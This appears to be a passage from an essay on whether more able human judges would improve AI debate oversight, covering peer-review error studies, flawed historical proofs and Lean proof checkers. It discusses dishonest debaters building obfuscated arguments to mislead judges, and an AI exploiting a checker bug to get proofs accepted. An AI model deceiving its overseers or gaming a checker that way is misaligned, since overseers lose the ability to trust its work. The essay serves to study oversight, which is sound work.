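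*SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for projects on intelligence amplification, acknowledges that genetic selection can only benefit future children. A child conceived by embryo selection in December 2026 would turn 18 in 2045 and, if they trained as a researcher and finished a doctorate at 27, would do so in 2054. Children from the stronger methods would be born later, because nobody can use those methods yet. But AI agents are already producing alignment research that somebody has to check.

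Developers who want a more intelligent judge can already gain more by recruiting one than by selecting embryos. The highest scorer among ten randomly chosen adults has an IQ of about 123 on average, a gain of 23 points, while selecting among ten embryos gains perhaps 6. The gain is larger with adults because they differ more than siblings do and can take the test themselves. Enhancement adds something new only if it produces people more able than anyone developers could recruit.

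Benson-Tilsen aims for large gains but writes in an *FAQ* that weaker methods would also be "fantastic". A commenter on his list of objections thought that even an average gain of 20 or 30 points might make a significant difference to problems such as alignment. Whether that is true for judges depends on how ability affects how well they detect errors.

### Who finds planted errors

The most direct way to measure how well people find errors is to plant some and count how many each person notices. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) did this in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, using a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish. They introduced eight weaknesses and sent the paper to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a review noticed two weaknesses on average. Nobody noticed more than five, and 16% noticed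 none.

Luck, rather than differences in ability, could explain most of the spread from zero to five. If every reviewer had the same one-in-four chance of noticing each weakness, about 10% would notice none, and only about one of the 221 would notice more than five. To separate skill from luck, researchers would have to test the same people several times and see whether the same ones did well each time.

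In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 BMJ reviewers, some of whom received training. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Some errors were much easier to notice than others. In all three papers, reviewers most often spotted a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

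Mathematical proofs are closer to the arguments in a debate, because one bad step can invalidate them. Alcock and Weber (2005), in *Proof validation in real analysis*, gave 13 undergraduates a short argument whose last line was true but didn't follow from the lines before it. Six rejected the argument, but only two for a sound mathematical reason. When the interviewer asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten rejected the argument. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the hope that debate can help judges find errors, since several students saw the error only after the interviewer pointed to the right step.

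In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a brief calculus argument was valid, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Most of those who accepted the argument still accepted it after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Pointing to the disputed step did not settle the matter because the mathematicians disagreed about what a proof at that level has to justify. A debate judge would need an agreed standard for proofs as well as the ability to apply it.

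Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed several hundred inspections of a short program by working engineers. On average, one engineer found about 53% of the faults and a pair found 76%. A pair would find 78% if their misses were independent, so the second engineer helped almost as much as an independent one would have. The engineers varied tenfold in how many faults they found per hour.

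None of these studies compared error-finding with scores on an intelligence test. The participants were reviewers, engineers, mathematicians and university students. Most had already been selected to some degree for ability, which would make any relation with IQ harder to see. The errors were also ones that someone could point to, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

### How far safety researchers agree

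The planted-error studies used texts with known mistakes, but judging alignment research also involves deciding which ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about this. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

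Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It rose to 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards. Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested agreed 60% of the time.

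The 77% is agreement between people, since nobody knows which proposals were really better. It also comes from pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, so it overstates how well researchers agree in general. With only 85 pairs behind the estimate, the margin of error is at least nine percentage points either way. If every pair did have a right answer, and researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, agreement of 77% would mean that each was right about 87% of the time:

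0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77.

If they shared a mistaken assumption, they could agree this often and be right much less often.

Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to classify why researchers disagreed:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
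| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and confusing text together account for 23% of the disagreements, and a more able reader would presumably have less trouble with both. Greater intelligence might also improve people's expectations about experiments, but they would not learn from it how much weight to put on novelty. The study can't show whether more able researchers judged better, because it had only ten researchers and no independent measure of ability or correctness.

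There may also be no wrong step for a judge to find. Bowkis and colleagues describe a safety assessment built from many pieces of research, each correct within its stated uncertainty. If the pieces share an assumption, as the two arguments about the iceberg might, checking each one more carefully would not reveal that the combined evidence is weaker than it looks.

### What one standard deviation might add

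The data allow only a rough estimate of how much faster a more able person would check an argument. Among a few hundred people, the best and worst are usually nearly six standard deviations apart. If Hatton's tenfold range in faults found per hour follows that pattern, each standard deviation of inspection skill multiplies the rate by about 1.5. If inspection skill had a correlation of 0.5 with IQ, an illustrative figure, 15 IQ points would make someone about 1.2 times as fast, and 50 points would make them about twice as fast. One extra level in a conjunctive argument with two subclaims per claim would cancel the 50-point gain.

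Some of the range in Hatton's study must be due to luck, so the true effect could be smaller. It could also be larger for long and difficult arguments, where a less able person may make no progress.

An enhanced inspector would plausibly miss fewer errors, but none of these studies measures how many fewer. In Hatton's study, adding a second inspector cut the share of faults missed from 47% to 24%, so one enhanced inspector would have to miss about half as many faults as an ordinary inspector to do as well as two ordinary people. The enhanced inspector would have the advantage if ordinary people all tend to miss the same errors, as the BMJ reviewers did to some extent.

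There is even less evidence on whether more able people can follow larger steps. *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out reasons the proof didn't state. Someone who can do this can check an argument that leaves more unstated. But the mathematicians had years of training that the students lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

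No published study seems to have measured people's general ability and then tested how well they detect deliberately hidden flaws in long arguments. This makes it harder both to enhance that skill and to forecast what enhancement would do. Benson-Tilsen points out that a trait that is hard to measure is also hard to increase, and that in practice intelligence amplification means raising IQ. Without a test of how well people judge long arguments, geneticists can't look for variants associated with that skill, so they can only raise IQ and hope that the skill improves too. Adults already differ in IQ by far more than embryo selection could add, so researchers could find out how closely IQ is related to the skill without enhancing anyone.

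## Long proofs whose errors experts missed

Nobody has measured whether more intelligent people are better at finding hidden flaws in long arguments, but experts have a long record of accepting mathematical proofs that turned out to be wrong. When Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could recognize obfuscated arguments by their appearance, they conceded that the false argument about RSA-2048 looks suspicious, but pointed out that people have believed various incorrect proofs for years.

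If experts missed those errors because they lacked the ability to find them, an enhanced judge should help. But a more patient reader or a machine might do just as well if the errors lasted because nobody checked every step.

| Argument | Length | Time before the problem came to light | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kempe's four-colour proof (1879) | 8 pages | 11 years | A map on which the method fails |
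| Mason's work on quasithin groups (about 1980) | about 800 pages | roughly a decade or more | Experts trying to use the manuscript |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem (about 1990) | 18 pages | 8 years, then 15 of uncertainty | A counterexample to the conclusion |
| Voevodsky's lemma (1992–93) | a paper of about 50 pages | 7 years | A check of every step |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (1993) | about 200 pages | 2 months | A referee reading line by line |
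| Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture (2012) | over 500 pages | 6 years; still disputed after that | Doubts about one corollary |

### Kempe's eight pages

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border always differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, argued for it roughly like this:

1. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Remove that country and colour the smaller map with four colours.
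2. If the neighbours of the gap use only three colours, give the missing country the fourth.
3. If they use all four, recolour part of the map until one colour no longer touches the gap.

Kempe recoloured maps by swapping the two colours throughout a connected patch of, say, blue and green countries. A single swap never gives two neighbours the same colour.

Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, traces the mistake to the case of an uncoloured country with five neighbours, coloured in order red, blue, yellow, green and blue. To free up blue, Kempe had to recolour both blue neighbours. He swapped blue with green in the patch around one, and blue with yellow in the patch around the other. Either swap works alone, but the two patches can touch, and then a green country and a neighbouring yellow one may both turn blue.

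Capable mathematicians read Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician Arthur Cayley suggested that Kempe publish it, and William Story read it closely enough to simplify parts of it. Charles Peirce, who had tried to prove the theorem himself in the 1860s, heard Story present it. Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published the refutation in 1890, and Kempe could not repair the proof. Charles de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the same error in 1896, apparently without knowing of Heawood's work.

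Two people found the error independently, so Kempe's earlier readers could probably have found it too. Sipka suggests that they missed it because Kempe's paper was almost all prose and never applied the method to a complicated map. Heawood drew such a map. It can be coloured with four colours, so it shows that Kempe's method fails, not that the theorem is false. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Heawood used what was left of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

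### A counterexample, but no error to point to

The case most like an obfuscated argument is a theorem about a correspondence between two kinds of abstract object, which Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published around 1990. In 1998, Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample, implying that the main result was false, but he could not say where the proof went wrong. Voevodsky (2014) recalled in *Univalent Foundations* that it was therefore unclear whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample.

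Simpson was in much the same position as the honest debater in the RSA example. Kapranov and Voevodsky were not dishonest, though. They had considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, went through the details for years without much progress, according to Nautilus. He believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013. A note in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* list for Voevodsky still says only that the error is "probably" in the proof of one lemma.

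Even exceptional ability did not make the flaw easy to find, though the proof was only 18 pages long. In one respect Voevodsky was a poor test of this, because he thought the proof had no flaw. Other mathematicians responded to the doubt by not using the theorem, as a cautious debate judge might, but nobody challenged its authors.

### The same author, seven years later

Voevodsky also made an error in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which other mathematicians relied on in their own work. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards without noticing the error. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky gave a series of lectures on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application.

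This is good evidence that checking helps, because Voevodsky missed the error for years and then found it. His ability had presumably not changed much, but now someone was following each step. Deligne's ability may have mattered too, since a listener who could not follow the lectures would have been little use as a checker.

Voevodsky said the episode had scared him. In his view, people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. An author's ability can therefore make an error less likely to be caught.

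The gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was found much faster. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, several referees divided up the manuscript. Nicholas Katz, a colleague at Princeton, read his part line by line and sent Wiles a question whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles answered most of them easily, but in August one exposed a real gap. He needed the help of his former student Richard Taylor to complete the proof, which he published in 1995 (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

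Katz was an expert who read all of his share of the proof and did not let unclear steps pass, so he did not need to suspect that part in advance. Few papers get such a careful reading, because few results are as famous.

Voevodsky gives another example, which is relevant to how large a step a judge should accept. In 1986, Spencer Bloch published a paper that depended on a lemma, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the lemma's proof. The new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument. An enhanced judge might be able to follow larger steps than other people, but experts also make mistakes by treating 30 pages of work as a single step.

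### Proofs that few people can read

Some proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. In *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, Solomon (1995) describes its proof as a vast literature, mostly published between 1955 and 1983. By about 1980, many mathematicians thought the proof was complete, according to an article by Michael Aschbacher excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*.

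One of the last parts of the classification of finite simple groups dealt with quasithin groups. Geoff Mason announced that he had classified them but never published the work. Aschbacher, in *Quasithin Groups*, explains that a few people had copies of the manuscript, which Mason had distributed slowly, section by section. They realized only years later that it was incomplete. Aschbacher had written a continuation that assumed Mason's results, but had read the manuscript only superficially. He and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages.

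More able readers would have had to read the manuscript to notice the gap sooner. Even experts commonly trust other people's reading of a proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs in the field, even after hearing their authors explain them.

Shinichi Mochizuki's work is the case where smarter judges would be most likely to help. In 2012, he posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. The papers rely on a large theory he developed, which few people had learned. Several readers had trouble with the proof of Corollary 3.12. In 2018, Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the work with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof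 of the corollary had a gap that small changes could not fix.

Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but the dispute continued.

Scholze and Stix had narrowed more than 500 pages to one statement, as a debater is supposed to do. That did not settle the dispute, because judging the statement requires understanding the theory around it. An enhanced judge might learn the theory faster than other people. But Scholze is already among the most able mathematicians alive, and his verdict did not persuade the other side.

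These cases are better evidence that finding problems in long proofs takes more checking than that it takes more ability. Everyone who found a problem was an expert, so the cases don't show that a patient layperson could have done it. But apart from Mochizuki's proof, they give little reason to think that finding the problems required more ability than existing experts had.

### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof instead of looking for a better reader. Thomas Hales did this after proving the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. His 1998 proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the computer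 calculations.

According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Hales wanted to convince the world that the proof was right. He led a team that rewrote it as a *formal proof*, finishing in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

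In a formal proof, every definition and inference is written in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker tests each inference against fixed rules. If an inference is missing or does not follow, the proof fails at that point. Kempe, for instance, could not have completed a formal proof, because he would have had to prove the false claim that making both swaps never leaves two neighbours with the same colour.

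A proof checker removes the main difficulty with obfuscated arguments, because it tests every step and so catches any false one without anyone needing to know where to look. The author has to write out the whole argument, but AI systems have made this much less of a restriction than it used to be.

### VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

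- the determinant, ad − bc
- the permanent, ad + bc

Larger tables have many more terms, but the only difference is still that some terms in the determinant have a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Fortnow, explains that the permanent is much harder. Calculating it for a table with n rows, using only additions and multiplications, takes at least

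2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is some positive constant. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

The paper is 70 pages long, and its formal version in the language Lean has roughly 73,000 lines, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote a day later that Lean had certified the proofs to a standard well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, had so far understood only a little of how the proofs worked, but he accepted the result and slightly raised his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP.

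By contrast, other mathematicians were unsure about an 18-page proof for 15 years after Simpson's counterexample. They had two conflicting arguments and no reliable way to find out which was wrong. If both had been written in Lean, at least one would have failed to check.

Other formal proofs are far too long for people to read. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof runs to 13 million lines partly because it also has to prove many of the earlier results that Wiles could cite. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains that the formal proof follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by other mathematicians. A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is even longer, at 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved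 the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it, and would probably miss a subtle error.

### What people still have to read

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the rules and definitions, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. For VP ≠ VNP, they have to check how the formal version defines the permanent, a calculation, and the number of operations in a calculation.

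Some mistakes in a statement would make it false, and so impossible to prove. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A statement that the permanent is hard to calculate would be false if it didn't exclude these systems.

Other mistakes would go undetected. Fortnow explains that a calculation may reuse its intermediate results any number of times. If the formal definition accidentally prohibited this, the theorem would show only that the permanent is hard to calculate without such reuse. The proof could still be valid, but the result would be weaker than it appeared.

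Published papers sometimes differ from their formal versions. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the published paper. Anyone who needs the stronger bound has to rely on the written proof.

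The checker is also software and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could in principle have let it accept a false proof. The post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it. One basic test is to list every assumption the proof uses but doesn't prove. Such tests matter more when training rewards an AI system for getting proofs accepted, since the system might learn to exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Running the proof through a second checker, written by different people, would make such exploits harder.

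Even so, formal proofs seem to be much safer than unchecked ones. Xena describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Formal checking gives the judge a much smaller task, though the judge's ability still matters. Reading a few definitions carefully takes knowledge of the subject, and a more able judge might be better at noticing that one is subtly wrong. Many people can also read the same definitions, which is not practical with 17.4 million lines of proof.

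### Limits of the comparison

The errors in the table were accidents. Kempe and Wiles wanted their proofs to be right and had good reason to help find any mistakes. A dishonest debater chooses subclaims that nobody can settle, so its errors should be harder to find than accidental ones.

In other ways the mathematicians' task was harder. Most of them did not know there was an error, and nobody paid them to look for one, whereas debaters are rewarded for finding errors. Most of the flawed proofs also had true conclusions, or conclusions that small changes could rescue. That made the errors less harmful but harder to notice, because a true theorem has no counterexample. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, so a separate argument against that conclusion may be available, as Simpson's was.

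The table also includes only problems that someone noticed. Suppose readers have a 50% chance each year of finding an easy error and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. After ten years, they will have found 99.9% of the easy errors but only 40% of the hard ones. Historical cases therefore probably make hidden errors look easier to find than they are. They also don't show how common such errors are, though Voevodsky's lecture alone mentions four serious ones in his own and neighbouring fields.

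The main limit on proof checkers is that most claims in alignment research cannot yet be stated formally. A researcher can formally define the permanent of a matrix in a few lines, but nobody has a comparable definition of honesty in an AI system or of what counts as evidence for it.

Proof checkers can still help with parts of the research. Leonardo de Moura originally developed Lean to prove that code is correct, so researchers could use it to verify some of the code behind an experiment. They would still have to judge whether the experiment measures what they care about. Lean could also check theorems about debate, and it would have rejected the flawed proof in the first version of the prover-estimator paper. But it could not establish that the evidence in a real safety argument is stable in the sense the corrected theorem requires.
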